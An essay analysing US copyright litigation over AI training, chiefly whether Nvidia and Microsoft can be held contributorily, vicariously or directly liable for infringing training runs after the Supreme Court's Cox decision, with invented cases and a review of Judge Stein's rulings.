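On May 5, 2026, Judge Jon Tigar let the claim go ahead. According to Loeb & Loeb, he found enough to suggest that Nvidia knew about the infringement, because it had allegedly trained its own models on The Pile before helping customers get the same data. He also rejected the argument that the authors needed to allege advertising to claim inducement. Advertising is one example of encouragement, and writing and distributing code to fetch the copyrighted files could be another.

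The judge's reasoning on tailoring is more important for companies that supply computing. Nvidia wanted him to consider whether the whole toolkit had lawful uses, which it clearly did. He looked only at the scripts, which allegedly "have no other purpose" than to speed up infringement, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's ISP piracy defense backfires as judge refuses to dismiss copyright lawsuit*. Nvidia could not protect a tool with no lawful use by including it in a larger product with many lawful uses.

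This seems sensible, since otherwise a company could avoid liability for almost any tool by bundling it with a legitimate one. But the outcome then depends on how a judge divides up the product. The authors' case was easier because the scripts were separate pieces of code, written for a named dataset. Picking out a part of a Betamax that was useful only for infringement would be much harder, because the same parts recorded programmes that copyright owners were happy to have copied.

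The ruling is also preliminary, because at this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. Nvidia may be able to disprove them. It has already argued that it trained one of its models on parts of The Pile other than the books. If customers could use the scripts to get those parts lawfully, the scripts might have a substantial noninfringing use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Scheduling Order* (2026) sets February 12, 2027 as the end of fact discovery, the stage at which each side obtains documents and testimony from the other. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar sets scheduling order in Nazemian v. NVIDIA* (2026) gives August 26, 2027 as the date of the hearing on whether the authors can represent a larger class.

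### Other rulings since *Cox*

A ruling against Twitter, now X, is harder to reconcile with *Cox*. A photographer's company said it had sent more than 100 notices about specific images and that Twitter had ignored them all. On March 31, 2026, another California court let the claims continue, according to *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The court distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The firm concludes that *Cox* does not protect a company that is willfully blind to specific infringement.

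This conclusion may not last. Thomas did mention Cox's warnings, but only as evidence that Cox had not induced anyone to infringe. He also repeated the rule from *Grokster* that failing to act against infringement is not enough by itself. Ochoa reads *Cox* literally to mean that even knowing about specific infringing files is not enough without some active step to promote infringement.

Higher courts may soon have to address the point. On April 6, 2026, the Supreme Court set aside a decision against Grande, another internet company, and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of *Cox*. In June, the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the film company Strike 3 continue its suit against Meta over AI training (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Strike 3 alleges that Meta itself downloaded the films using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, so the case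 is less relevant to suppliers.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a start-up rents 64 H100s for two weeks through a cloud company's website, paying about $43,000 at $2 per chip-hour. It trains a small model on pirated novels. A publisher finds out and writes to the cloud company, which does nothing. Before *Cox*, the letter would have been a serious legal threat, because after receiving it the company knew about the infringement and could easily have ended the rental. Under *Cox*, the company has a strong defence, because it did not encourage the infringement and its chips have many lawful uses. The Twitter ruling is still a good reason to answer the letter, since a company that ignores repeated notices may have to pay to defend a lawsuit even if it wins.

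Suppose an infrastructure provider spends three years building a 100,000-chip cluster around one lab's language models. Its engineers know that the lab trains on trillions of tokens of text and assume that much of it is under copyright. A court later rules that some of the copying was infringement. The provider tailored the cluster to the lab, but not necessarily to infringement, because the same chips and cables could train a model on licensed books or text in the public domain. Under *Sony*, it is enough that the cluster is capable of such uses, even if this lab never makes them.

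Like the authors who sued Nvidia, the copyright owner could try to define the service more narrowly, as training one lab's models on that lab's data. But it would struggle to identify a part of the cluster comparable to Nvidia's scripts. Text is a list of tokens by the time it reaches the chips, and a fast network moves the results of processing pirated and licensed text in the same way.

Inducement would be the copyright owner's better argument, and the records of joint engineering could matter to it. A message in which the provider's engineer urges the lab to add a pirated library because it would improve the model might well be a specific act of encouragement, but hundreds of messages about slow memory would not be. A longer collaboration gives the copyright owner more records to search, but the owner still has to find evidence of encouragement in them.

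Finally, suppose the provider delivers the same cluster with a script on its storage servers that downloads books from a known pirate site, removes the formatting and converts them to tokens. A court following the Nvidia ruling would probably look at the script separately, so the lawful uses of the other equipment would not help the provider much. The provider could lose on both routes, because the script has no substantial lawful use and supplying it encourages the lab to copy the books. If the script fetched 196,640 books and all qualified for statutory damages, even the minimum of $750 each would come to about $147 million.

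If nobody ran the script, there would be no infringement for the provider to contribute to. If the script could download text from any address the user typed in, it would look much more like a Betamax, unless the provider also told the lab which address to use. Building the cluster for one lab makes no difference to this claim, because a cloud company that put the same pirate-site script on machines it rented out by the hour would face the same two arguments.

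## The dispute over the supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI

The claims about Microsoft's supercomputer are part of a group of lawsuits that Judge Sidney Stein is handling together in federal court in New York. The plaintiffs are newspapers and book authors, and the book authors want to represent a larger class. Both groups argued that Microsoft helped OpenAI copy their work by building the company a "bespoke" machine. After *Cox*, knowingly helping someone infringe was no longer enough for liability, so the plaintiffs needed to argue that building such a machine showed an intent to infringe.

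### Copying by OpenAI and copying by users

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, making two separate claims of contributory infringement, according to *The Times's Response to OpenAI's Motion for Judgment on the Pleadings* (2026). The first alleged that OpenAI infringed by copying articles to train its models, and that Microsoft "materially contributed to and directly assisted in" that copying. The second concerned ChatGPT's output. A user who gets ChatGPT to reproduce an article may also be infringing, and the Times claimed that both OpenAI and Microsoft would then have contributed to the user's infringement.

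The supercomputer matters mainly to the training claim. For the claim about users, the Times relied on other alleged conduct by the two companies, such as developing models that could reproduce articles and deciding what the products would output. A court could also decide the two claims differently, for example by holding that training was fair use but that a user who printed out a whole article had infringed.

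Eight regional newspapers, including the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post, made the same two claims in April 2024, according to Daily News (2026). The Authors Guild and a group of writers had already sued OpenAI in September 2023, and later added Microsoft as a defendant. Julian Sancton brought a similar case for owners of nonfiction works that included a contributory infringement claim from the start, according to Knowing Machines' *Sancton v. OpenAI*. In their combined complaint, the book authors accuse Microsoft of contributing to OpenAI's copying in training, but not to copying by users.

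In April 2025 Stein let the newspapers' contributory claims go ahead (Southern District of New York (2025)). At the time, a plaintiff in New York could base such a claim on inducement, tailoring or material contribution. The newspapers relied on material contribution, which was the easiest to prove and which the Supreme Court abolished eleven months later.

### The newspapers ask to change their theory

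OpenAI acted first, asking Stein in June 2026 to throw out the contributory claims against it because of *Cox* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *New York Times' contributory infringement claims fails under Supreme Court's standard*, 2026). On June 25 the Times agreed to drop the claim about users. It asked to keep the training claim against Microsoft on the new grounds that Microsoft had induced OpenAI's infringement and had supplied OpenAI with tools tailored to infringement. The regional newspapers made the same request.

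Both argued that this would cause no delay. They said they had learned the relevant facts from documents and testimony Microsoft and OpenAI had already provided, and that they wanted no further discovery.

The public cannot see most of those facts, because both briefs are blank where they should describe Microsoft's "specific acts" of encouragement. In one partly visible sentence of its brief, the Times wrote that the "principal object" of certain services was "to download copyrighted works" and give OpenAI copies of them. This sounds like software or a data service, since hardware does not download anything by itself.

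The proposed new complaint has similar gaps. The New York Times's earlier version listed two ways Microsoft was involved in creating and selling GPT models: it built the computing systems and combined the models with its Bing search engine. The new version lists four, but the next four pages are blank, so a reader can't find out what the other two are.

The two missing items may well be a copy of the Bing index and a crawler. The Bing index is the copy of the web that Microsoft's search engine searches, and a crawler is a program that visits web pages and saves their contents. In a later brief, which became public in October, the newspapers allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the index and secretly ran a crawler for it, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026).

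Some internal documents have also become public. In one, a Microsoft director called the use of news articles "an astonishing theft of unprecedented proportions", according to Law360's *'Astonishing Theft'*. The remark is weak evidence of contributory liability under *Cox*, though a jury might find it damning, because it shows that someone at Microsoft thought the copying was wrong but not that Microsoft had encouraged OpenAI to do it.

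### What Judge Stein decided in August

Microsoft opposed the newspapers' request. It called inducement and tailoring "brand new" claims and said they had been "long available to them", as quoted in MLex's *News outlets shouldn't have chance to amend US copyright claims, Microsoft says* (2026).

Stein agreed on August 6. A party that misses a judge's deadline for changing a complaint must show good cause. The newspapers said that *Cox* had changed the law, but Stein replied that it had only removed material contribution. Inducement and tailoring were already valid theories before the decision, so the newspapers could have relied on them from the beginning. He found no good cause "at this late stage of the litigations" (quoted in MLex, 2026).

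He also disagreed that the change would cause no delay, because he would have to reopen discovery into Microsoft's intent and into whether its services were "tailored to infringement" (quoted in Microsoft, 2026). The newspapers thought they had enough evidence on both points, but Microsoft had not had a reason to collect evidence in its defence.

Stein therefore based the order on timing. He did not decide whether a machine built for one lab can be tailored to infringement, or whether this one was. His remark about discovery may mean that he thought the answer would depend on evidence, but he was explaining the burden of a late change, so the remark is a weak guide to his view.

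The order's permanent dismissal was also narrow. According to the text quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, it covered the newspapers' material contribution claims about copying by *users*, which they had already agreed to drop. Stein dismissed these claims "with prejudice", so the newspapers cannot bring them again.

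This left the newspapers' original claim about OpenAI's own copying, which now rested on a theory the Supreme Court had rejected. On August 11 Microsoft's lawyers asked all the plaintiffs to withdraw their contributory claims. The newspapers withdrew theirs, but the authors refused.

Microsoft has since told Stein that the newspapers recognised the tailoring argument as a "non-starter". This is an overstatement, because the newspapers tried to make that argument in June and gave up only after Stein refused to let them. The Times still calls the system "bespoke" in its current complaint, where the description now supports other kinds of claim against Microsoft.

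| Plaintiffs | Whose copying | Theory against Microsoft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | OpenAI's, in training | Material contribution | The newspapers withdrew it after the August order |
| Newspapers | OpenAI's, in training | Inducement and tailoring | Stein refused to let them add it so late |
| Newspapers | Users', through outputs | Material contribution | The newspapers dropped it, and Stein dismissed it for good |
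| Book authors | OpenAI's, in training | Material contribution, according to Microsoft; also tailoring, according to the authors | Apparently undecided in late November 2026 |

### Microsoft's motion against the authors

On September 4 Microsoft moved for judgment on the pleadings, asking Stein to dismiss the authors' claim. For this kind of motion, the judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would make the defendant liable. He does not look at the documents the parties have collected since. The authors therefore can't use sealed evidence about data or crawlers to save the claim unless they had already alleged something similar.

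Microsoft argues that the authors' complaint repeats the old material contribution theory almost word for word and never uses the word "induce" or "encourage." It quotes their allegation that Microsoft "materially contributed and facilitated" OpenAI's infringement by investing billions of dollars and by "designing, creating, and maintaining the bespoke supercomputing system" that OpenAI used to copy their books. The authors also allege that Microsoft "knew, or had reason to know" about the infringement.

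A plaintiff can describe encouragement without using the word, so the word's absence is not a strong argument in itself. But Microsoft also went through the allegations about its conduct, which concern money, computing capacity, design, testing, maintenance, engineering support and what Microsoft knew. None of these is an allegation that Microsoft urged OpenAI to use pirated books.

Microsoft says the authors responded that they had already alleged tailoring by calling the supercomputer "bespoke", "specialized" and "tailored". PayAuthors' *Authors ask the court to deny Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) reports that, in an October 24 brief opposing a separate Microsoft motion, the authors again argued that the company is contributorily liable, along with other theories. Much of that brief's factual section is also blacked out.

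Stein could grant the September motion without deciding whether customisation can show intent, by holding only that the authors had alleged nothing except material contribution. The authors might then ask to add a clearer tailoring claim, and Microsoft would cite the August order to argue that they too were late.

### The argument from customisation to intent

The plaintiffs' argument is easiest to assess as a series of steps. The Times made the fullest version in its proposed complaint, and the authors' version overlaps with it:

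1. The system was not a general-purpose computer.
2. Microsoft built it exclusively for OpenAI.
3. Microsoft designed it to train models on nearly the whole internet, which includes the plaintiffs' work.
4. Microsoft therefore intended OpenAI to copy that work.

Microsoft wrote its September replies about the authors' complaint, but most of them would apply to the Times's version too.

In paragraph 69, the Times alleges that the infrastructure was "not just general purpose computer systems" for OpenAI to use as it liked. As evidence, it quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who said in February 2023 that AI work was so different from what came before that Microsoft had to "completely rethink even the datacenter". There is good evidence that Microsoft had large training runs in mind, although Nadella may have been exaggerating for a television audience, and Microsoft was already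 offering other customers the same types of chip and network in 2020.

Microsoft replies that customising a product for a customer or a task is not the same as tailoring it to infringement. "General purpose" can describe either how many kinds of computing a machine does well or how many lawful uses it has. A newspaper's printing press is very specialised, but it can print a pirated novel as easily as the newspaper. The Times has evidence that the supercomputer was specialised for certain kinds of computing, but the test in *Cox* depends on its lawful uses.

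The Times relies on Microsoft's own statements that it built the system exclusively for OpenAI, and Microsoft does not contest them in its motion. *Cox* was an easy case partly because Cox had millions of subscribers, most of whom presumably used the internet lawfully. An exclusive system has only one user, and if that user infringes with it every day, the system may have lawful uses only in theory.

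The plaintiffs could find some support for this view in the wording of *Cox*. Thomas wrote that a plaintiff can show intent if the service is tailored to "that infringement", which could mean the specific infringement by that customer. On this reading, only OpenAI's possible uses of the machine would matter, not another lab's. But OpenAI could train on text it had permission to use, so reserving the machine for OpenAI would not limit the machine to unlawful uses.

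### Could OpenAI have trained on lawful text?

Of the four steps, the two sides disagree most about the claim concerning the machine's purpose. The Times alleges that Microsoft designed the system to train models on "essentially the whole internet", with extra weight on Times articles. It concludes in paragraph 198 that the system has no other "substantial or commercially significant" use that would be lawful.

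The authors' own complaint contradicts this argument. Microsoft quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI "could have" trained on works in the public domain, or paid for a licence. The authors presumably wanted to show that OpenAI had no excuse for copying their books. Microsoft points out that OpenAI would have used the same supercomputer in either case. It also notes that the authors never allege that all training is infringement.

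The Times did not admit this as plainly, but its own history raises a similar problem. It says it contacted Microsoft and OpenAI in April 2023 and spent months negotiating for fair value for its content. With an agreement, OpenAI could have lawfully trained on Times articles using the same kind of machine. It is hard to see how the Times can offer to license a use and also maintain that the equipment for that use has no lawful purpose.

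However, Microsoft's argument also has a weakness. In its fair use brief, filed the same day as this motion, Microsoft says that a language model needs an enormous amount of varied text, and that developers scrape the internet because it is "the only place" to get enough. A plaintiff could use that statement to argue that training on licensed text alone was never a realistic plan for a machine of this size, so the possibility of using it that way is a weak defence.

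This argument has some force but probably fails. The internet includes plenty of text that is in the public domain or that its owners let anyone copy. Microsoft can also argue that scraping for training is fair use, which would make the most realistic plan lawful too. And under *Cox*, it is enough that the machine is *capable* of substantial lawful use.

### From purpose to intent

If a court accepts that Microsoft designed the system so that OpenAI could train on the whole internet, then Microsoft in some sense intended the copying that training involves. The plaintiffs would like the court to end its analysis of intent there, because they are suing over that copying.

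But Thomas required the supplier to have intended that its service "be used for infringement", and copying is not always infringement. Microsoft could have wanted OpenAI to copy billions of web pages while honestly believing that this was legal. The Court in *Cox* did not need to decide whether a supplier is liable if it intends the copying but is mistaken about the law. A court might be reluctant to let a company escape liability by saying it misunderstood copyright. But large parts of the AI industry have argued publicly for years that such copying is fair use, and it would be odd to treat a sincere belief in that argument as proof of a plan to infringe.

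Microsoft's more direct reply is that a plaintiff can prove intent in only two ways, and inferring it from the purpose of a custom design isn't one of them. To prove inducement, the plaintiff must show "purposeful conduct" that encouraged infringement. Microsoft took that phrase from *Santora v. Hachette*, a July 2026 decision in which another judge in the same district dismissed an inducement claim for lack of such conduct. Microsoft also argues that a company that keeps supplying computers and technical help after learning of infringement has made only a material contribution, which seems right under *Cox*.

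### Same machine, different data

A simple way to test whether a machine is tailored to infringement is to keep the machine the same and change the data. Suppose OpenAI trains two models, one after the other, on the supercomputer that Microsoft announced in 2020. It trains the first only on books in the public domain and articles it has paid for, and the second on an equal amount of text from a pirate library.

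The machine doesn't have to change between the two runs, because the chips do the same arithmetic on both collections. An engineer who inspected the chips, cables and cooling system afterwards could not tell which run came first. The machine is therefore not "tailored to infringement" if that phrase describes a property of the machine itself.

The plaintiffs could object that the two collections would not be the same size in practice. The open internet had much more text than a lab could license in 2020, and perhaps Microsoft chose such a large machine because it expected OpenAI to use all of that text. If so, the machine's size would be evidence of the plan to copy.

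The supercomputer's size indicates how much computing Microsoft expected it to do, but is only weak evidence of who owned the training text. Training compute depends on the number of parameters as well as the amount of text, so a lab with a tenth as much text could use the same amount of computing by training a model with ten times as many parameters or by going through its text ten times. Either choice would probably give a worse model for the money.

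The experiment does not so easily answer the Times's allegation that Microsoft "curated its platform" to feature Times articles disproportionately. Labs normally give some text more weight by repeating it in the training set, which is a decision about data, not hardware. If the preference were instead a property of the platform, changing the data would mean changing the platform, but the Times does not explain in the public parts of its complaint how Microsoft could have built such a preference into a supercomputer. If Microsoft's engineers did help choose the articles, that would be significant evidence about their conduct, not about the supercomputer.

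### Same machine, added tools and data

The other test is to keep the machine the same and have Microsoft supply something more. This is not entirely hypothetical, because the newspapers allege that Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy of the Bing index. Microsoft accepts that it gave OpenAI portions of the index but denies that this affects the fair use question.

If Microsoft gave OpenAI a general web crawler without instructions, the crawler would be no more tailored to infringement than the supercomputer is. Search engines depend on crawlers, and researchers and archives use them too.

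Suppose Microsoft sets up the crawler to visit a list of newspaper sites, save every article and deliver the text ready for training. The case then begins to look like the one against Nvidia, in which the judge considered a few download scripts separately from the rest of the toolkit. Microsoft could still argue that some of the newspapers would allow the copying, or that the copying was fair use. But it could no longer point to a crawler's many other uses, because it had set this one up for a single job. Choosing the list and running the program for OpenAI could also count as specific acts of encouragement.

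Finally, Microsoft might skip the crawler and give OpenAI the articles themselves. Microsoft made the copies to run a search engine, which may well be lawful, but OpenAI wants them for something else. A court might consider the lawful uses of the index in general, or only those of the copy that Microsoft delivered to OpenAI. The copyright owners may not need contributory liability here, since they can argue, as the authors now do, that Microsoft infringed directly by distributing their work.

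As with the pirate-site script in the earlier example, the supercomputer adds almost nothing to any of these versions.

This may be why the newspapers put other services first in June. Where the proposed complaint discusses tailoring, the Times makes its redacted allegations first and then introduces the supercomputer with the words "In addition".

### How a fair use ruling could make the question moot

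Stein may never have to decide any of this. In its second motion of September 4, Microsoft asks for summary judgment, meaning a decision without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. It argues that training a language model is fair use. Microsoft adds in a footnote that a ruling to that effect would "independently foreclose" the contributory claim, since there would be no infringement by OpenAI for it to contribute to. The authors filed their own summary judgment motion against both companies the same day (Authors Guild (2026)).

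Microsoft relies heavily on two 2025 decisions in which California judges found that training was highly transformative, meaning it used the books for a new and different purpose. The US government also supports Microsoft, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Neither the decisions nor the government's view binds Stein.

The parties also disagree about whether the models harm the market for books. Entangled Text's *Microsoft says print sales of 125 books in the authors' case fell* (2026) reports that the authors' expert extracted 437 verbatim passages from 43 of 212 books, while Microsoft found none in logs from its Copilot assistant for 202 titles. These results are compatible because the expert was testing whether a model could be made to repeat a book, while the logs are evidence of what people normally ask for. Microsoft also said that print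 sales of 125 of the books had declined more slowly since ChatGPT and Copilot came out. This weakly supports Microsoft's case, but it doesn't show what sales would have been without those products.

If Stein rules that everything OpenAI did with the books was fair use, the authors' contributory claim fails and the design of the supercomputer becomes irrelevant. If he rules that none of it was, the authors will have shown infringement by OpenAI but will still have to show that Microsoft intended it.

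A split decision is also possible. The authors argue that OpenAI infringed when it downloaded books from LibGen, a pirate library, whatever it did with them later. In one of the California cases, the judge suggested that downloading from such sites might be "inherently, irredeemably infringing". Microsoft says this was a passing remark, and that downloading for training is as lawful as the training itself. It also says it took no part in the downloads, and repeated this in October, according to PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026).

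If Stein held that the training was fair but the downloads were not, the argument from customisation would be weaker, because OpenAI needed a supercomputer to train its models but anyone can download a book with an ordinary computer. The authors would have to connect the downloads to Microsoft in another way, such as through the servers where OpenAI kept the files.

Even a partial win on fair use would help Microsoft argue that the supercomputer was not tailored to infringement. In the Betamax case, the Supreme Court counted fair uses of the video recorder as noninfringing. If Stein found that OpenAI could lawfully train on some unlicensed text, such as web pages, but not on pirated novels, then training on web pages would be a substantial noninfringing use of the supercomputer. Microsoft would no longer need to rely on the possibility of training on licensed or public-domain text, which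 never took place.

By November 24 the two sides had nearly finished their written arguments on fair use. The losing side will probably appeal. If Stein rules for Microsoft on fair use alone and an appeals court reverses him, the courts could have to return to the question of what Microsoft intended when it built the supercomputer.

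## Whether the owner of the machine controls what is done on it

Microsoft's intentions matter only to the contributory claim. An infrastructure provider can also be liable for a training run in two other ways, which *Cox* did not change. A company is vicariously liable for someone else's infringement if it profited directly from the infringement and could have supervised the infringer. It is directly liable if it made or distributed the copies itself. The book authors and the newspapers make both claims against Microsoft.

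Neither claim requires proof that Microsoft wanted OpenAI to infringe, or even knew about it. A complete win on fair use would still end the vicarious claim.

### Supervision and profit

In *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H. L. Green* (1963), the federal appeals court that covers New York held a department store chain liable for bootleg records sold by another company that ran the chain's record counters. The chain was liable because it kept the right to supervise the counters and took 10% or 12% of their sales. The court contrasted it with a landlord who charges a fixed rent and has no say in the tenant's business. A company that provides computing infrastructure can resemble either the chain or the landlord.

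The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) lists what courts have since accepted as evidence that a company has the "right and ability to supervise" an infringer. The company doesn't need formal authority if the infringer depends on it for direction. A 2009 New York decision against Usenet.com, which sold access to online message boards, also accepted the power to block the infringer's access for any reason. In a 2024 case involving the internet company Frontier, a New York bankruptcy judge added that a company with this power must use it to the "fullest extent" to escape liability.

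Read literally, these decisions would mean that almost anyone who rents out computers meets the first element, since a cloud company can nearly always suspend an account. Two decisions from the federal appeals court that covers California suggest some limits. The "fullest extent" rule comes from the court's 2001 decision against Napster, but that decision also limited Napster's duty to what its system could check, which included the names of songs but not the contents of the files. In 2007 the court held that the power to stop processing payments did not by itself give Visa the ability to supervise pirate websites, which could have carried on copying without it. An infrastructure provider has more power than Visa had, because shutting down its computers stops a training run.

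The second element is a "direct financial interest" in the infringement. Evidence of this can include a share of the infringer's sales, as in the department store case, or proof that the infringement attracted customers. In *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), the appeals court for New York accepted evidence that infringement had increased the number of subscribers.

### Why Cox was not vicariously liable

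The jury in the Cox case found the company vicariously as well as contributorily liable. The trial judge accepted the theory that Cox profited by keeping accused infringers as paying customers. But subscribers paid a flat rate, as Cox (2024) emphasised, so the company earned no more from one who shared pirated songs than from one who did not.

Cox won on appeal in the Fourth Circuit's *Sony Music Entertainment v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2024) because the music companies had not proved a causal link between the infringement and the money Cox made. They could have done so by showing that infringement drew customers to Cox or persuaded them to pay more. According to the National Law Review, courts had treated AOL similarly because nobody showed that pirated material on its service had brought in subscribers.

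The judges wrote that the benefit "must flow directly" from the infringement, but it is hard to say how close that link must be. Goldman wrote in *Internet Access Providers Can Be Contributorily Liable for Subscribers' Infringements* that he had "no idea" what the phrase means. He also noted that a company can have a direct financial interest without making any profit, as Napster did.

The music companies asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. Sony Music Entertainment's *Reply in Support of Certiorari* (2024) argued that a company should be liable if it profits from the operation in which the infringement takes place, even if it earns nothing extra from the infringement. In June 2025 the Court denied this petition and agreed to hear only Cox's, on contributory liability, so the ruling on vicarious liability stands. It does not bind Judge Stein, because New York is under a different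 appeals court, but the Virginia-based judges who issued it cited *MP3tunes*, which does bind him.

### A cloud landlord and a dedicated cluster

Three facts matter most when a court compares an infrastructure provider with a landlord: whether the provider can cut the customer off, what it knows in practice about the customer's work, and whether it earns more when the customer succeeds.

| | Ordinary cloud rental | Dedicated cluster that the lab runs for a flat fee | Microsoft and OpenAI, on public evidence |
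|---|---|---|---|
| Power to cut off the customer | Yes, usually under standard terms | Physically yes, but the contract may restrict it | Physically yes; the contract terms are secret |
| Practical knowledge of the work | Usually little | Knows the customer and the type of job | Close engineering contact; knowledge of the books is disputed |
| Pay that varies with the customer's success | Only if the customer rents more | No | Yes, through a share of profits, according to the Times |

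The owner of a machine built for one lab has no more power to switch it off than a cloud company has over the machines it rents out, and may have less legal freedom to do so. A lab that plans its business around one cluster for several years has good reason to demand a contract that prevents sudden suspension, while a customer who signs up on a website has to accept the cloud company's terms.

Dedicating a machine to one lab affects what the owner knows more than what it controls. Vicarious liability does not require knowledge, but a company can supervise better if it knows what is happening. Even so, an owner that works closely with the lab may be unable to tell which books are in the training data. Under *Napster*, a court might not expect the owner to police files that its system does not read.

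The third fact probably matters most, because nearly every infrastructure provider can cut off a customer but few share in the customer's profits. Hourly rental is a harder case than a flat fee, since the supplier earns more if the lab trains on more text.

GPT-3 shows how small this effect could be. According to the Authors Guild, OpenAI built two datasets from the pirate library LibGen and disguised them as "Books1" and "Books2" in its published research. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists each as 8% of the training mix. If a supplier charged by the chip-hour, about 16% of its fee for the run would have been for processing those books. But OpenAI set the total amount of text in advance, so without the books it could have repeated other text or added web pages, and the supplier would have earned the same fee. To prove a direct financial interest, the authors would have to show that the books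 made the run longer or brought the supplier a customer it would not otherwise have had.

If the lab pays a fixed sum for the whole cluster, even this weak connection disappears. A dedicated cluster on those terms is more like the landlord's building than the record counter, even if its design is unusual.

### What Microsoft could have stopped

In paragraph 102 of its proposed complaint, The New York Times alleges that Microsoft could have prevented OpenAI from training on "any particular work" because it had "physical control of the supercomputer" and legal and financial influence over OpenAI. This paragraph was already in the complaint as paragraph 94, and it also supports the vicarious claim. It is not part of the new contributory theory that Stein rejected in August.

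Physical control is good evidence that Microsoft could have stopped a whole training run. It is weaker evidence that Microsoft could have removed one article, because Microsoft would first have had to find it in OpenAI's data. Under the broad rule in the Usenet.com decision, the power to stop everything may be enough to establish control. But this argument does not depend on the machine being custom-built, because a company that rents out ordinary servers by the hour also has physical control of them.

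The Times has better evidence of close involvement. It quotes Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who said of OpenAI in 2023, "We are below them, above them, around them." He added that Microsoft optimised low-level software and built tools as well as infrastructure, which is more than an ordinary landlord does. But a few months earlier he had described a clearer division of work, in which Microsoft built the infrastructure while OpenAI was "innovating on the algorithms and the training". Low-level software makes the chips run faster whatever text they are processing, so work on it is not evidence that Microsoft chose or reviewed the data.

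The Times also alleges that the two companies selected the training datasets together, which would be much stronger evidence of supervision. In support, it quotes Nadella saying that Microsoft had "done a lot of work" on the quality and provenance of training data, but he was speaking generally about AI safety and did not say that Microsoft had approved the data for any particular GPT model.

### The authors' motion and Microsoft's reply

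On September 4, 2026, the authors asked Stein to hold Microsoft vicariously liable without a trial. They say Microsoft had the right and ability to supervise OpenAI, failed to use it fully, and had a direct financial interest in the infringement. Their argument on this point takes up less than a page, and most of the facts in it are blacked out, so the public can't read what the right was, what Microsoft failed to do, or how it made money.

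The missing facts seem to come from three agreements that the companies signed in 2019, 2021 and 2023. The Authors Guild says that under these agreements OpenAI shared its technology and Microsoft invested a total of $13 billion. A term that let Microsoft inspect or veto training data would make the authors' case very strong, but one that only let it receive finished models would help the case much less. The Times's proposed complaint also says, after several blank pages, that Microsoft "never exercised that right", but the description of the right is hidden.

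The dates weaken part of the authors' claim. OpenAI first downloaded books from LibGen in October and November 2018, before it signed its first agreement with Microsoft in June 2019, so Microsoft could hardly have supervised those downloads under that agreement. OpenAI went back to LibGen later, apparently after Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion, but the exact dates are blacked out. The case for supervision is stronger for the training of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because the Times says that every GPT model after the first was trained on Microsoft's machines.

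Microsoft filed its opposition on October 23. According to PayAuthors, the company argues that it did none of the downloading and so cannot be directly or vicariously liable for it. This argument is strong against the direct claim but weak against the vicarious claim, because vicarious liability exists to cover companies that did not commit the infringement themselves, such as the department store chain, which did not make the bootleg records.

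Microsoft also argues that OpenAI used data from pirate libraries only for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, before Microsoft gained a contractual right to demand retraining. That right gave Microsoft some formal power over how OpenAI trained its models, but if Microsoft is right about the timing, it came too late to prevent the training on LibGen books. The authors are also suing over later models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the retraining right might help their case if OpenAI trained those models on infringing copies from other sources.

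A right to demand retraining does not by itself give control of the original training run. The public documents don't give the exact terms, so Microsoft might have been able to use the right only after OpenAI had finished a model, or only for certain reasons. But if Microsoft could have refused any model trained on pirated books, OpenAI would have had a strong incentive to leave them out.

On profit, Microsoft looks much less like a landlord. The Times alleges that Microsoft was to receive 75% of the profits of OpenAI's main business until it recovered its investment. Microsoft also put OpenAI's models into its own products, including a $30-a-month assistant for its office software. Microsoft's financial interest resembles the department store's share of record sales more than Cox's flat monthly fee.

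The authors still have to connect this money to their books. The Authors Guild quotes an OpenAI employee who thought a model's behaviour was "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and says both companies valued books for the quality of their writing. If LibGen made GPT-3 noticeably better, and a better model brought in paying customers, Microsoft benefited from the infringement. Microsoft responds, in its fair use argument, that one author's work is an "infinitesimal fraction" of the text. That is true of a single novel but less convincing for two datasets that made up 16% of the training mix. A court that followed the Fourth Circuit closely might still want evidence that the books attracted customers or led them to pay more.

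In its own September 4 motion, Microsoft did not dispute either element of vicarious liability and relied on fair use to defeat the claim. If Stein rejects the fair use defense, he could still find the facts about control and profit too disputed to decide without a trial. There was no sign of a ruling by November 24, when Entangled Text reported on the case.

### Who makes a copy on someone else's computer

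Direct liability usually depends on who made the copy. This can be hard to determine when one company owns the hardware and another runs the job, because training makes copies at many stages, from assembling the dataset to loading text into the chips' memory.

The leading case in New York is *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). CSC, better known as Cablevision, let cable customers use a remote control to record programmes on equipment at its premises. Film and television companies argued that Cablevision was making the copies because it owned, housed and maintained the equipment. The appeals court disagreed. As Microsoft quotes the decision, a direct infringer is the one whose "volitional conduct", meaning a deliberate act, causes the copy to be made. The customer performed that act by pressing the button, and Cablevision's system responded automatically.

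On this reasoning, a lab that logs in to a cluster and starts a training run makes the copies, even though they are on the infrastructure provider's equipment. The result is probably the same if the provider manages the scheduler, since the software carries out the lab's instructions as Cablevision's recorder carried out its customers'. It also makes no difference whether the lab has the whole cluster or a few rented servers, because a recorder built for a single household would still have copied only what that household chose.

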